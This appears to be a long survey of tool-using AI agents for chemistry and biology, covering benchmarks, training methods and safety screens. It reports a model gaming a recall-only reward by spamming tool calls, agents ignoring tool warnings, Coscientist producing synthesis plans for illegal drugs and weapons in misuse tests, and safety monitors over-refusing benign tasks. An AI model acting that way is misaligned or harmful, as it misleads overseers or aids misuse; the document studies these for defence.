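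The team made no such refinements for 52 biology and medicine questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult general test. Biomni got 17.3% right, only about two questions more than the coding agent, which got 12.8%. The base model alone got 6.0%.

Huang and colleagues also tested a version of Biomni that worked in ReAct-style steps instead of planning through code. On eight realistic tasks, such as diagnosing rare diseases and choosing genes to study, the full system's average relative gain was 20.4% over the ReAct-style version and 402.3% over the base model without tools. Averages of relative gains exaggerate, since a task on which the base model scores near zero can produce a very large percentage. Still, tools and code together evidently mattered more than the difference between Biomni's planning and ReAct's.

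Biomni also designed a procedure for inserting a short DNA sequence into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes. A scientist followed it exactly, and both samples sequenced afterwards were correct.

*Science* published the work in July 2026. Stanford University's *Meet Biomni* (2026) reports that more than 10,000 laboratories use a prototype, which has the same numbers of tools, packages and databases as in the preprint. Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scientists Build an AI Lab Partner* (2026) reports that over 15,000 scientists gave it 100,000 tasks in its first nine months as an open-source project. These figures show that scientists find it useful enough to try, but they don't measure how often its results are right.

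The best approach depends partly on how fast the field changes. When a manufacturer releases a new robot module, an agent like Coscientist may need only the new manual. An agent like ChemCrow needs someone to write a tool, but that tool can check its input and return an exact answer, which a page of instructions can't do. Mining papers makes sense for a field as broad as biomedicine, if the builders have the resources to test what they find.

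### Testing whether tools help

*ChemToolAgent* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest evidence that tools can fail to help. They extended ChemCrow into a ReAct agent with 29 tools and compared it with its base models working alone. The specialised tasks had 50 examples each, and the exam results are averages of three runs.

| Task | GPT-4o alone (% correct) | GPT-4o with tools | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
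|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a molecule from its SMILES string | 0 | 70 | 2 | 70 |
| Predict a drug's side effects | 44 | 70 | 62 | 68 |
| Predict the product of a reaction | 12 | 78 | 22 | 80 |
| Work back from a product to its ingredients | 0 | 42 | 0 | 42 |
| High-school and college exam questions | 80.5 | 71.0 | 76.7 | 70.0 |
| College calculation questions | 60.7 | 60.1 | 60.7 | 65.9 |
| Graduate-level questions | 40.5 | 33.8 | 52.3 | 45.9 |

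Tools greatly improved scores on most of the specialised tasks, for which a program exists that does almost exactly what the task requires. With tools, the two models scored nearly the same on these tasks, presumably because their answers came mostly from the tools.

On exam questions, the tools usually made the models worse. A chemist helped the team read GPT-4o's errors on the high-school and college questions and attributed over 90% of them to faulty reasoning. In those cases, the agent's overall method was right, but it misapplied a fact or chose the wrong option after a correct analysis. Yu and colleagues suspect that choosing tools and reading their output distract the model from the question, but they didn't test this directly.

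Instructions could also contribute to such losses. Bran and colleagues told ChemCrow to prefer its tools to its own knowledge, which suits synthesis tasks but could make its answers worse on questions the model can already answer.

Yu and colleagues used models from 2024. *Crucible* by Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), a much larger and more recent test, gave 14 models 1,078 chemistry tasks and access to 75 specialised tools, including real programs for quantum chemistry and synthesis planning. Each model ran as a single ReAct agent, with no separate planner or critic. Software graded the results, so fluent writing did not raise a model's score.

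Every model did much better with tools. The best, GLM-5.3, scored 0.545 out of 1 with them and 0.239 without. The weakest, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, scored 0.302 with them and 0.148 without. Better models generally gained more, so tools didn't make up for a weak base model.

Two features of the comparison favour tools. Turning the tools off also removed Python, so the gain includes the benefit of being able to run calculations. In addition, 70 of the tasks give little or no credit without tools, because the agent has to run experiments or simulations and the grader checks that it did. But even if GLM-5.3 earned nothing on those 70 tasks without tools, they would account for only about 0.03 of its gain of 0.31.

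The best score on each type of task shows how much room for improvement remains. These are some of the 12 types:

| Task | What counts as success | Best score of any model |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the energy barrier of a reaction | Within 2 kcal/mol | 0.829 |
| Turn a written procedure into a structured protocol | Agreement with the reference, with partial credit | 0.715 |
| Design a molecule to a specification | Passes every check | 0.632 |
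| Identify a molecule from its spectra | First choice has its atoms connected correctly | 0.587 |
| Find good reaction conditions in a few experiments | Improvement over random search | 0.464 |
| Plan a synthesis | The route from a patent is among up to ten proposals | 0.310 |
| Predict a reaction's yield | Within 10 percentage points | 0.260 |

Some of the low scores reflect strict grading. A workable synthesis counts as a failure if it differs from the patent's, and the two DeepSeek models lost more credit to such mismatches than to unusable routes. Strict grading doesn't explain the low scores on yield prediction, where even the best model only matched a program that always guesses the same number. None of the 14 models was a Claude, GPT-6 or Gemini model, so the strongest current models might do better.

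Together, the two studies suggest that tools help most when the task requires a calculation, a database or a specialised prediction, and can hinder a capable model that already has the knowledge. A builder should therefore test the base model alone on the intended tasks before adding tools, and let the agent answer without using them.

### Wrong tools, wrong inputs and wrong outputs

Errors in choosing tools can be hard to notice because the wrong tool often returns a plausible answer. In *Can Coding Agents Tackle Early-Stage Drug Discovery?*, Akyürek, Tu and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 66 tasks and access to Biomni's tools. In one task, the agents had to find the electric charge of a drug molecule bound to a protein. Claude Code reported 0, the value of a formal charge field in a reference entry, but that entry described the molecule in its standard form. Codex and Gemini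 CLI added up the charges recorded for the molecule's atoms in the protein's structure file and got the right answer, −1. A tool's description could prevent this error by stating what the tool doesn't measure.

An agent can also choose the right program but set it up badly. In a Crucible task, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning calculated an energy barrier with a method that couldn't properly describe a negatively charged ion. All six calculations finished normally, but the answer was wrong.

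In another drug-discovery task, Codex gave a tool the wrong input. It had to find small molecules associated with certain peptides and predict how a liver enzyme would break them down. It took the question to mean the metal ions in a crystal structure, and ran the prediction on a zinc ion. A chemist would have stopped before running it, because the enzyme can't break down a single atom. But the tool returned a number, and Codex put it in the final table. The loop has no check for this kind of error, so the tool should reject inputs outside the range its developers built it for.

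Tools can give wrong results even when the agent uses them correctly. Of GPT-4o's 102 errors on specialised tasks in the ChemToolAgent study, more than 99% came from the tools, mostly neural networks that predict reactions or properties. The agent usually chose the right tool and used it correctly, but the tool's prediction was wrong. Better prompts would do little to fix this. A builder can improve the predictor, or have the agent look up a measured value first and use the prediction only if there is none.

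Checking one tool against another may catch some errors, but Yu and colleagues found that conflicting outputs could also cause the agent to make mistakes. The model has to choose which output to use, and it can go wrong even when the tools are right. In the ChemCrow preprint, the team ran one task five times. The tools predicted the correct products every time, but in two runs GPT-4 misread one of the structures and described a double bond that wasn't there.

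Agents also ignore clear warnings. In Crucible, a tool flagged Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's preferred structure as having the wrong molecular formula, but the model still ranked it first and put a candidate with the correct formula second. On seven design tasks that had no solution, the models submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts, sometimes after concluding that a constraint "cannot be satisfied".

When a program can check a requirement, such as a molecular formula, the scaffold can reject any answer that fails. Other mistakes are errors of judgement. GLM-5.3's reasoning included the possibility that an additive might disable a palladium catalyst, but rejected it as "speculative". The model predicted a yield of 80%, whereas the measured yield was 0.5%.

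General knowledge of a field can even hurt an agent's performance. In the optimisation tasks, agents chose a ligand, a molecule that binds to the palladium and affects how well it works. The three best models overall began with XPhos or SPhos and rarely tried triphenylphosphine, an older and simpler ligand that had the highest average yield in most of the tasks. Ling-3.0-Flash, which ranked twelfth overall, did best at optimisation. A builder could reduce this bias by requiring the first few experiments to cover different kinds of ligand.

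### When there are too many tools

Biomni has 150 specialised tools. If their descriptions were as long as those of Claude Code's tools, they would take up about 72,500 tokens of a basic ReAct agent's context at every turn. Even with caching, the model would still have to pick out the few tools it needs.

It is less clear whether the number of tools itself reduces accuracy. Yu and colleagues suggest that longer contexts may have caused the reasoning errors, but they never varied only the number of tools. Their agent, with 29 tools, also outperformed ChemCrow, with 18, on all the exam questions. Its tools were better built, so the comparison shows that quality can outweigh number but leaves open whether extra tools do harm.

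Biomni uses a model to select tools for each request, which keeps the context short, but the model may leave out a tool that the main agent needs. The agent may then not realise that the tool exists, and may write a poor substitute or give up. Letting the agent request another search for tools partway through a task helps. Builders can also keep the list of tools short by following Biomni's rule of not making a tool for anything that a few lines of code can do.

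### Knowing which steps to take

Even with good tools, an agent may not know how a specialist would combine them. In the drug-discovery test, the best of the three agents averaged 62% on the 61 tasks that all three attempted. The tasks that all three failed were mostly the longest. On a question about melanoma, for example, each agent first looked for genes linked to that cancer but ended up counting harmful variants linked to any disease, and so chose the wrong gene.

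Akyürek and colleagues then reran some of the tasks that no agent had solved, supplying an expert's method that listed the steps and tools to use, but not the answer or any intermediate result. Agents then solved most of these tasks. They might have solved some on a second attempt anyway, and several of the researchers work for Phylo, the company that now develops Biomni. Still, the result suggests that the agents often lacked a procedure, which a specialist can write down without building new software.

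## Training the model on scientific tool use

An expert's written method helps an agent only while the method is in the agent's context, and someone has to write one for each kind of task. A model trained on trajectories can instead learn which tool to call and when, how to read the result, and when to stop.

### Small models and 3,000 trajectories

In the original ReAct paper, Yao and colleagues trained PaLM models with 8 and 62 billion parameters on 3,000 trajectories in which prompted ReAct had answered a question correctly. On HotpotQA, this training took ReAct from the worst of the four basic methods to the best. The trained 8-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on the 62-billion-parameter model, and the trained 62-billion-parameter model beat every prompting method on PaLM-540B.

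Training on direct answers or chains of thought worked much less well than training on trajectories. Yao and colleagues argue that this is because such training mostly teaches a model to memorise facts, some of them false, while trajectories teach it how to look facts up, a skill that carries over to new questions.

Selecting trajectories by their final answer lets some bad reasoning through. The team found hallucinations in 6% of the correct runs they read by hand. At that rate, about 180 of the 3,000 trajectories used to train the small models would have reached the right answer through bad reasoning.

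### Imitating successful runs

Yao and colleagues used imitation, also known as supervised fine-tuning or behaviour cloning. It has three steps:

1. Collect trajectories from people, from a stronger model or from the model itself.
2. Discard those that fail a check, such as a wrong final answer.
3. Adjust the model's weights so that each token in the remaining trajectories becomes more probable, given the tokens before it.

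For a trajectory of tokens w₁ to w_N, the third step reduces this quantity, called the loss:

L = − Σᵢ mᵢ · log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)

mᵢ is 1 if token i counts toward the loss and 0 otherwise. Yao and colleagues counted every token, including those in the observations. Newer methods usually set mᵢ to 0 for tool outputs, which is called masking. The model still reads these outputs, but masking means it isn't trained to predict them.

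*R1-Searcher* (2025), which describes a model trained to use a search engine, justifies masking on the grounds that the model isn't supposed to write the retrieved documents. In the cation run, the words "The precipitate dissolves" came from the lab bench. Training a model to predict them would give it practice at guessing experimental results. Masking also seems to help in practice. In *Search-R1* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained with masking did consistently better than one trained without it, and its training was more stable.

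### Cloning genes and searching papers

*Aviary* (Narayanan, Ponnapati and colleagues, 2024) applied imitation to biology. It describes an agent's task as a language decision process, with a state s, such as a set of DNA sequences and files, that the agent can't see in full. The agent sends an action a, written as text. The state then changes to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a text observation and a reward R(s, a). Yao and colleagues had defined a thought as a kind of action, but *Aviary* counts only tool calls as actions. It treats a thought as part of how the agent arrives at its next action, so each ReAct step samples from the model twice, first for the reasoning and then for the tool call.

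One of their tasks was molecular cloning, in which biologists cut and join pieces of DNA and copy the result in living cells. The agent had software for labelling the parts of a plasmid, designing primers and simulating the assembly. The base model, Llama-3.1-8B, solved only 1% of the questions, which gave it too few successes to learn from. The team therefore started training with 2,841 successful trajectories from a larger model.

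They then switched to expert iteration. In each round, the model attempts the training questions, the program adds its successful runs to the collection, and the model trains on the collection again. Eight rounds added 14 percentage points to what imitation had achieved. Some of what the agent had to learn was specific to this setup, such as that the questions number the positions in a sequence from 1 but the tools number them from 0.

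The same model improved from 30% to 72% on questions that required finding a passage in the scientific literature, mostly by imitating 430 trajectories. Because both tests were multiple-choice, Narayanan and colleagues could also take a vote over 32 runs, which added about 20 points. With voting, the small model did better than a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent on cloning questions but worse on literature questions.

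The third biological task was to propose mutations that make a protein more stable. The team raised the agent's score without training it for this task, by allowing it 16 attempts at each protein and counting the one that did best in simulation.

The agent trained by behavior cloning produced shorter and less varied runs than the ones it imitated. This is efficient for textbook questions, but an agent that uses only a few approaches might do worse on an unfamiliar problem.

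### Learning from a score

Expert iteration discards failed runs, whereas reinforcement learning also uses them:

1. The model runs the loop several times on the same question, usually with real tools.
2. A program scores each run.
3. The program compares each score with the group's average.
4. Training makes the model's text in above-average runs more probable and its text in below-average runs less probable.
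5. The updated model produces new runs, and the cycle repeats.

In a common version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), run k with score Rₖ gets this weight, called its advantage:

Aₖ = (Rₖ − average score) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

If two of five runs score 1 and the others score 0, the successes get +1.22 and the failures get −0.82. If all five fail, no run is above average and the model learns nothing from that question, which is why most teams begin with imitation.

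Two studies on the same chemistry benchmark show how far a plain loop can get this way. In the earlier one, *CheMatAgent*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a more elaborate design. They gathered 137 chemistry and materials tools, trained one model to choose tools and another to fill in the arguments, and had the system search over many possible sequences of calls. Two more trained models acted as critics, one scoring each step and the other the final answer. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the search requires extra computation.

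In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) kept the benchmark and tools but trained a single model to run a plain ReAct loop. They computed its reward by comparing its tool calls with a reference list. The table shows how well each version chose tools, on a scale explained below, and how many of its answers to 200 questions a GPT-4o-mini judge accepted.

| Training | Qwen-2.5-7B: tool choice (F1) | Qwen-2.5-7B: answers accepted (%) | Llama-3.1-8B: tool choice (F1) | Llama-3.1-8B: answers accepted (%) |
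|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 54.0 | 51.3 | 24.5 |
| Imitation only | 93.5 | 65.5 | 94.8 | 69.5 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 92.1 | 60.0 | 94.5 | 62.5 |
| Both | 95.8 | 68.5 | 95.9 | 64.0 |
| CheMatAgent's tree search (best result) | 90.8 | 67.3 | 92.5 | 72.3 |

The single model chose tools better than the tree search did. Its answers were about as good as the tree search's with Qwen but clearly worse with Llama. Dariani and colleagues also found that imitation alone helped more than reinforcement learning alone. For Llama, adding reinforcement learning after imitation lowered the share of accepted answers. The drop is only 11 questions and may be chance, but the reward did not depend on the final answer, so nothing in that stage would have kept the answers good.

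Training explains only part of the improvement over CheMatAgent. Untrained Qwen got 22.5% of its answers accepted in Wu and colleagues' basic set-up and 54% in Dariani and colleagues' loop. Measuring the value of training therefore requires running the untrained model in the same scaffold as the trained one.

The reward also needs care. In one experiment it depended only on recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made. The model responded by making 18.33 calls per question, when the reference answers averaged 3.15. Half of them were repeats, and in 97% of runs it used up its allowance of calls without answering. A laboratory agent with this habit would waste a lot of reagent. The remedy was to include precision, the share of the model's calls that were correct:

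F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The spamming model had 98% recall but 20% precision, for an F1 of 33%. Models trained on F1 made about three calls per question and always finished.

### Deciding which step deserves the credit

A single score for a whole run gives little information about which step was wrong. Suppose the agent in the cation run had done the same tests and then answered "silver". Only the last inference would be mistaken, but training on the final score would also make the acid test and the heating less probable, though both were sensible. This partly evens out over a large number of runs, since good steps turn up more often in successful ones.

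Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ProtAgent*, measured how much this matters. Their agent receives a protein's sequence and uses real bioinformatics programs to answer a question about it, such as which type of enzyme it is. It has at most four steps. A first successful use of a new tool earns 0.25, a repeated action costs 0.30, and the final answer earns a larger reward that depends mainly on its quality. The return for step t is the reward for that step plus everything that comes later:

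Gₜ = rₜ + Gₜ₊₁

If the agent makes a useful call, repeats it, and then gives an answer worth 2, the first call's return is 1.95, the repeated call's is 1.70, and the answer's is 2. With one score for the whole run, all three steps would get 1.95, and the repeated call would look as good as the useful one.

Over three training runs of each kind, the average success rate was 61.4% with step-by-step returns and 42.7% with whole-run scores. Imitation alone had already reached 40.2%, so the whole-run scores apparently added little. Step-by-step returns only partly solve the problem, because later rewards count towards earlier steps, and a sensible first call still gets a low return when the answer is wrong.

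Whole-run scores can also work well. In *Solvent*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name to plan chemical syntheses by working backwards from a target molecule to ingredients that a chemist can buy. The model proposes a route, checks which ingredients are in stock and revises the route, for up to five turns. In the last stage of training, 80% of the reward was for a valid route. The rest was for checking the stock and using the right format, and counted only if the route succeeded. This stage roughly doubled Solvent's success rate. The earlier stages had already brought the rate to nearly 30%, which may have helped by giving the last stage plenty of successes and failures to compare.

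None of these rewards measures whether the reasoning was sound, and the developers of Corral argue for training on the reasoning itself.

### Small trained models against large general ones

ProtAgent and Solvent each have 8 billion parameters, and both did about as well on their own tasks as GPT-5.5, a far more expensive general model.

| Model | Protein questions (% success) | Synthesis planning (% success) |
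|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 14.1 | 0.2 |
| Trained 8-billion model | 61.0 (ProtAgent) | 61.9 (Solvent) |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.8 | 63.6 |

These are large gains, but both tests favour the trained model. An answer to a protein question counts as a success if it contains more than half of the reference answer's tokens, so practice with the expected wording helps. The large model DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking succeeded on only 1% of the enzyme questions with the same tools. On the questions that needed a database, it nearly always used a relevant tool eventually, but its first call was to a relevant tool only 2% of the time. It had four steps in total, so a slow start left few for finding the answer. Its low score seems to reflect unfamiliarity with the test more than a lack of knowledge about proteins.

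The program that judged the routes in the test had also supplied the reward in Solvent's training. Solvent could therefore have learned what that program accepts, including any chemistry it wrongly accepts, while GPT-5.5 could not have. Nobody made the molecules in a laboratory to check the routes.

### Longer tasks and more tools

Most of these agents needed only a few steps. In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 1,780 tools for physics, chemistry, biology and materials science, and tested models in a ReAct-style loop on 259 tasks. GPT-5 succeeded on 58.8% of tasks that needed up to three steps and 34.6% of those that needed eight or more. The average success rate across all the models fell from 47.4% to 16.4%.

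Ordinary accumulation of errors could explain most of this. If each step has a 78% chance of success, three steps in a row all succeed 47% of the time, and eight in a row only 14%. Errors also tended to persist. The typical model changed its behaviour after only about a third of error messages.

Shen and colleagues then produced training data by working backwards from the tools. They linked two tools whenever one's output could serve as the other's input, followed a path through these links, and ran the tools along it. A language model wrote a question that the path would answer, with the intermediate results disguised. For instance, a turbidity reading of 47.3 became "slightly cloudy". When a call failed, the researchers kept both the failure and the corrected call.

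Training an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate 11,074 of these trajectories raised its score from 23.4% to 30.1%, above that of a 235-billion-parameter model from the same family. On the longest tasks, its score rose from 7.0% to 20.3%. The team reports results from the best of several saved versions of the model, so the true gain is probably a little smaller.

The model's score depended heavily on its training data. Without examples of recovery from errors, it reached only 26.6%. Training on non-scientific tools, such as calendars and web search, lowered it to 18.5%, below its starting score. But training on physics tools alone also improved its performance in chemistry. Developers with little data from one field may therefore gain more by adding data from another science than by adding data from general office tasks.

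Reinforcement learning with live tools may also teach a model to recover from failed tool calls. Dariani and colleagues saw their model correct failed calls, although the examples it had imitated contained only successful ones.

### What remains of the ReAct prompt

General models learned to reason between tool calls through the same kind of training, but on broader tasks. Search-R1 uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to alternate between reasoning and web searches. *DeepTool* adds rewards for intermediate steps, and its model did better when it could write more at each step. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* applies the same pattern in a general model that also runs code and calls other software.

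The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) still calls ReAct the canonical control loop for tool use by prompting. Trained models keep the loop, but the worked examples are now mostly in the training data rather than the prompt. Dariani and colleagues' prompt lists the tools, tells the model to think about only the next call, and includes a single worked example. With a current general model, a builder can often leave out even that example and write only the task, the tools and any local rules.

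### Training a specialist or waiting for a better general model

A specialised model can lose its lead quickly. *S1-NexusAgent* (2026) reports that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general model, scored 76.1 on a set of biomedical tasks, while Biomni-R0-32B, a specialised biomedical model, scored 66.9. The two ran in different scaffolds, so the base model may not explain the whole gap. In *ToolUniverse* (2025), Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and a large library of scientific tools scored 99.5% on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Aviary's small model had reached 89% on similar questions only by voting over 945 runs. GPT-5.5, which ProtAgent and Solvent roughly matched, is also no longer among the strongest general models.

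The training itself is cheap. *MolHop* (2026) describes an agent that redesigns the core of a molecule. Its training took about 3 hours of imitation and 18 hours of reinforcement learning on four graphics processors, which would cost $210 at $2.50 per processor-hour. In 2024, one run of Aviary's cloning agent cost $0.00066, compared with $0.07 for the Claude agent. At those prices, the savings would cover $210 after about 3,000 runs. The larger expense is usually the staff time to build the tools, the training questions and a reward that the model can't exploit.

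A specialist model also needs upkeep as its tools change. Dariani and colleagues had to drop 57 of their 1,623 training questions whose reference answers no longer matched what the tools returned, in most cases because an online service had changed. ProtAgent's reference answers for one type of question came from version 5.0 of a prediction program, but the agent used version 6.0. It did badly on those questions, though the team didn't test whether the mismatch was the cause.

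Training a specialist model makes most sense for a narrow task that will run many thousands of times, that a program can score reliably, and whose tools rarely change. It can also be the only option when confidential data must stay on site, since an 8-billion-parameter model runs on local hardware. For varied or open-ended research, a strong general model with good tools is usually the better choice, and the builder can replace it when a better one comes out.

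Developers can also store an agent's lessons as text instead of training them into the model's weights. In *Process-Reward Tactic Evolution for Long-Horizon Bioinformatics Workflows*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) have an agent practise on data-analysis tasks while programs check each stage of its work. The system turns successes and failures into a library of written tactics, which the agent consults on new tasks. Such a library should be much easier to move to a new base model than trained weights are.

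## Screening for dangerous chemicals and biological work

Better tools and training make an agent more useful to whoever runs it, including someone who wants to cause harm. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* uses the term "dual use" to describe chemistry research that "has the potential to be used for harm as well as for good". Its examples include studies of toxicity, flammability and some drug properties.

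### Why the loop has no screen

ReAct's formal definition has no category for dangerous actions and no step at which the program could refuse one. In the original experiments, the only safeguard was that Yao and colleagues had left anything dangerous out of A, the set of permitted actions.

That approach works when every use of an action is harmless. But suppose a chemist's agent has an action order[compound]. Ordering table salt and ordering a weapons precursor are the same action with different text in the brackets, and removing the action would also prevent the harmless orders. The program has to examine each request, which takes an extra function g that ReAct doesn't have:

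run aₜ only if g(cₜ, aₜ) = allow

Here aₜ is the proposed action and cₜ is the context. A simple version of g uses only the action. A stronger version also uses the history, because some actions are dangerous only in combination with earlier ones.

The scaffold should run the check itself and stop if the result is bad, rather than offer the check as one more tool and instruct the model to use it. If the model called the tool in 97% of runs, 3 in every 100 harmful requests would go unscreened, however good the tool was. The model might also continue after a warning, as one did in the Crucible tests.

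### Where a check can go

*Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) recommends letting the model propose any action but using controls outside the model to decide which proposals can become physical experiments. These controls could include identity checks, limits on the chemicals in stock, lists of allowed actions and approval in stages. The paper adds that safety can't depend solely on one generative model approving another.

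A builder can put checks in six places:

| Place | What the check can examine | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The request | The user's words and perhaps identity | Hazards that appear later in the work |
| The plan | All the intended steps together | Changes made after results arrive |
| Each tool call | The exact substance, sequence or settings | The purpose of a series of calls, unless the check reads the history |
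| The tool's output | What the tool found or designed | Knowledge already in the model's weights |
| The order to a supplier | The material and the customer | Computational work, which needs no order |
| The base model | The conversation, through trained refusals and separate classifiers | Whatever the scaffold does outside the conversation |

A plain ReAct agent may never write a plan, so the second check requires one of the arrangements that plan first. The fourth check is easy to overlook. A user might ask a design program for a new medicine and receive a highly toxic molecule, even though nothing in the request was suspicious. The scaffold can screen such a result before it enters the model's context or reaches the user.

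### ChemCrow's safety tools

The preprint by Bran and colleagues describes three safety tools. The first looks up a compound's CAS registry number in two sets of lists. One is from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons and covers chemical weapons and their precursors, and the other is an export-control list of precursors from the Australia Group, an informal group of governments. The lookup runs automatically when a user asks how to make a compound or asks ChemCrow to make it, and ChemCrow stops if there is a match.

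The second tool checks whether the international hazard-labelling system classes the compound as explosive. It also runs automatically on synthesis requests and returns a warning or an error.

The third tool uses PubChem to summarize a compound's risks to the person handling it, its hazard labels, its environmental effects, and whether it is a known controlled chemical. Where PubChem has no information, GPT-4 may fill the gap from its training, as long as the summary notes this. When a user asked about making paracetamol, ChemCrow found no match on the lists, continued, and included general safety advice in its answer.

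The two automatic tools can stop a run, but the summary is only advice. The summary is also the least reliable of the three when data are missing, because the model may invent a reassuring property as easily as it may invent a solubility value.

Looking up a number in a list takes little time or computation, and the reason for a refusal is obvious. But a list covers only known compounds and the kind of harm its compilers had in mind. *Controlling risks of AI in chemical science with agents* (2023) describes a user asking for ten substances with effects similar to those of a medicine for pain and opioid dependency. ChemCrow provided relevant information despite its safety tools. The weapons lists probably helped little here because the concern was drug abuse. In an example from Bran and colleagues, however, ChemCrow refused to propose compounds similar to a controlled chemical.

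Part of the inconsistency may come from how ChemCrow applies its rules. In the journal version of their paper, Bran and colleagues describe the safety guidelines as partly hard-coded and partly prompted. A hard-coded rule runs every time, whereas a prompted rule depends on the model following it.

ChemCrow also asks the user for permission before it starts a synthesis on the robot. This could prevent an accident, because the user may notice a mistake, but it does nothing about misuse. To prevent misuse, someone other than the user who requested the synthesis has to approve it.

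### Coscientist's misuse tests

ChemCrow's developers built a screen, while Coscientist's developers tested their system without a dedicated one. In the preprint that introduced Coscientist, *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes, 2023), they asked it to make illegal drugs and chemical weapons, identifying the compounds by common name, systematic name, CAS number or SMILES string. Nobody carried out any of the syntheses.

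Of the 11 prompts:

- Four (36%) led to a synthesis plan, and the agent then tried to consult the documentation needed to carry it out.
- Five led to a refusal, but only after the agent had searched the web.
- Two led to an immediate refusal because the model recognised the compound's common name.

With only 11 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the 36% runs from about 11% to 69%. The model was also an early version of GPT-4, so the figure is weak evidence of how often a current model would comply.

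In the five late refusals, the agent stopped because a search result identified the compound, so the loop of searching and reasoning did help. But the refusals depended on what the search happened to return. Checking a suitable list before the first step would have been more dependable for compounds on that list.

Boiko and colleagues acknowledge that the system can recognise misuse mainly when the compound is already known. They consider fully monitored cloud laboratories safer than machines that a user controls over the internet, because the laboratory's operator can add its own screening. The operator's screening also works no matter which agent sent the procedure.

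### Why biology is harder than a list of chemicals

A pure chemical compound has a definite structure, so experts can agree on a list of dangerous compounds and a program can check for matches. Lists of dangerous organisms and toxins also exist, but they cover a smaller share of the biological risks.

A stretch of DNA matters mainly for what it does in a living cell, and scientists often can't tell this from the sequence alone. Dangerous organisms also share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match between a researcher's sequence and one from a dangerous organism may show only that both code for the same basic cellular machinery. Quantity is also a weaker guide to risk for organisms than for chemicals. A laboratory can limit how much of a chemical it keeps in stock, but a small sample of an organism can reproduce into a large one.

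A screen that checks only a gene's name cannot distinguish a routine edit from an illegal edit of the same gene. The researchers who tested CRISPR-GPT switched off genes in cultured cancer cells, which is ordinary laboratory work. Editing those genes in a human embryo could pass the change on to later generations, and is illegal in the United States and many other countries.

Qu and colleagues therefore built CRISPR-GPT so that users must name the organism. If the target is human tissue or organs, the system displays a warning, links to an international moratorium on heritable gene editing, and asks the user to confirm that they have read the guidelines and understand the risks. If the request involves dangerous viruses or human germline cells, which pass DNA on to children, the system stops with an error.

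The fixed workflow helps because a free ReAct loop could reach the design stage without establishing which organism is involved. The warning and confirmation should help a well-meaning beginner who doesn't know the rules, but they are unlikely to deter a determined user. Qu and colleagues give examples of the system stopping or warning as intended, but these don't show how often it would miss a harmful request or block a legitimate one.

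CRISPR-GPT also has a privacy filter. It blocks any prompt containing a run of 20 or more DNA or RNA letters before the text goes to an outside language model, because a long human sequence could identify a patient. Since the outside model never receives the sequence, it can't screen it for misuse, and that check has to happen elsewhere.

### Checking several stages of a run

*SafeScientist* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts monitors at four stages of an agent system that turns a request into a draft research paper. The first screens the request with two detectors, one for its meaning and one for known attack patterns, and rejects it if either flags it. The second follows the agents' discussion and intervenes on ethical grounds. The third checks how the agents use scientific tools, and the fourth reviews the finished paper.

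The team also built a benchmark, SciSafetyBench, with 240 risky research tasks in six fields and 120 tasks involving simulated laboratory tools. They compared SafeScientist with two existing systems on 20 of the biology tasks and used GPT-4o to score safety.

| System | Requests rejected (%) | Safety score (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist | 0 | 2.45 |
| Agent Laboratory | 15 | 2.45 |
| SafeScientist without the request monitor | 0 | 3.30 |
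| SafeScientist with the request monitor | 90 | 4.83 |

The average score of 4.83 is high largely because every rejected task automatically scored 5. If 18 of the 20 tasks scored 5, the other two must have averaged 3.3, the same as without the request monitor. The whole improvement from 3.30 to 4.83 therefore came from refusing tasks. The paper's headline figure, a 35% improvement in safety, matches the rise from 2.45 to 3.30 and is better evidence that the later monitors improve the work itself.

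The benchmark also can't show whether the system refuses the right requests. All 240 tasks are risky, so a program that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. In half the tasks the user has no harmful intent, and the danger comes from an unintended consequence or from the procedure. A random sample of 20 would contain about ten such tasks, yet only two of the 20 got through, so most of the well-meaning users were probably refused too. Zhu and colleagues designed one detector with a "warning" label for research that is risky but still worth doing, which seems to suit these tasks.

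The tool monitor helped most against deliberate interference. When another agent gave malicious instructions, the monitor raised the share of safe tool calls from 5.8% to 47.5%. With ordinary instructions, the share rose from 43.3% to 50.0%. Even with the monitor, at least half of the calls were unsafe in both cases, which would be unacceptable on real equipment.

### Dangerous combinations of harmless steps

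SafeScientist's monitors work separately, so a warning about the request doesn't reach the tool monitor, which also judges each call without considering earlier ones. *SciTrace* (Swaminathan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the system to deal with both problems. It adds a shared record of risk that carries warnings from one stage to the next, and a second check that judges each proposed tool call together with all the earlier ones. This check, a version of g that uses the full context, can allow, change or block a call, and it suggests a safer alternative when it intervenes.

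In one biology task, the agent made three requests to databases and prediction software. SafeScientist approved each one, but together they pointed towards dangerous work on a pathogen. SciTrace blocked the third request and suggested using a harmless organism instead.

In 80 tasks, SafeScientist approved every call but GPT-4o judged the whole sequence unsafe. SciTrace caught 63 of them (78.8%), including 15 of 18 in biology and 13 of 16 in chemistry. It did worse in information science, catching 9 of 14, possibly because leaks of private data follow different patterns from the physical syntheses SciTrace was designed to catch.

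Swaminathan and colleagues also tested the two additions separately, using the open model Qwen2.5-72B.

| Version | Safe tool calls (%) | Requests rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeScientist | 78.1 | 87.0 |
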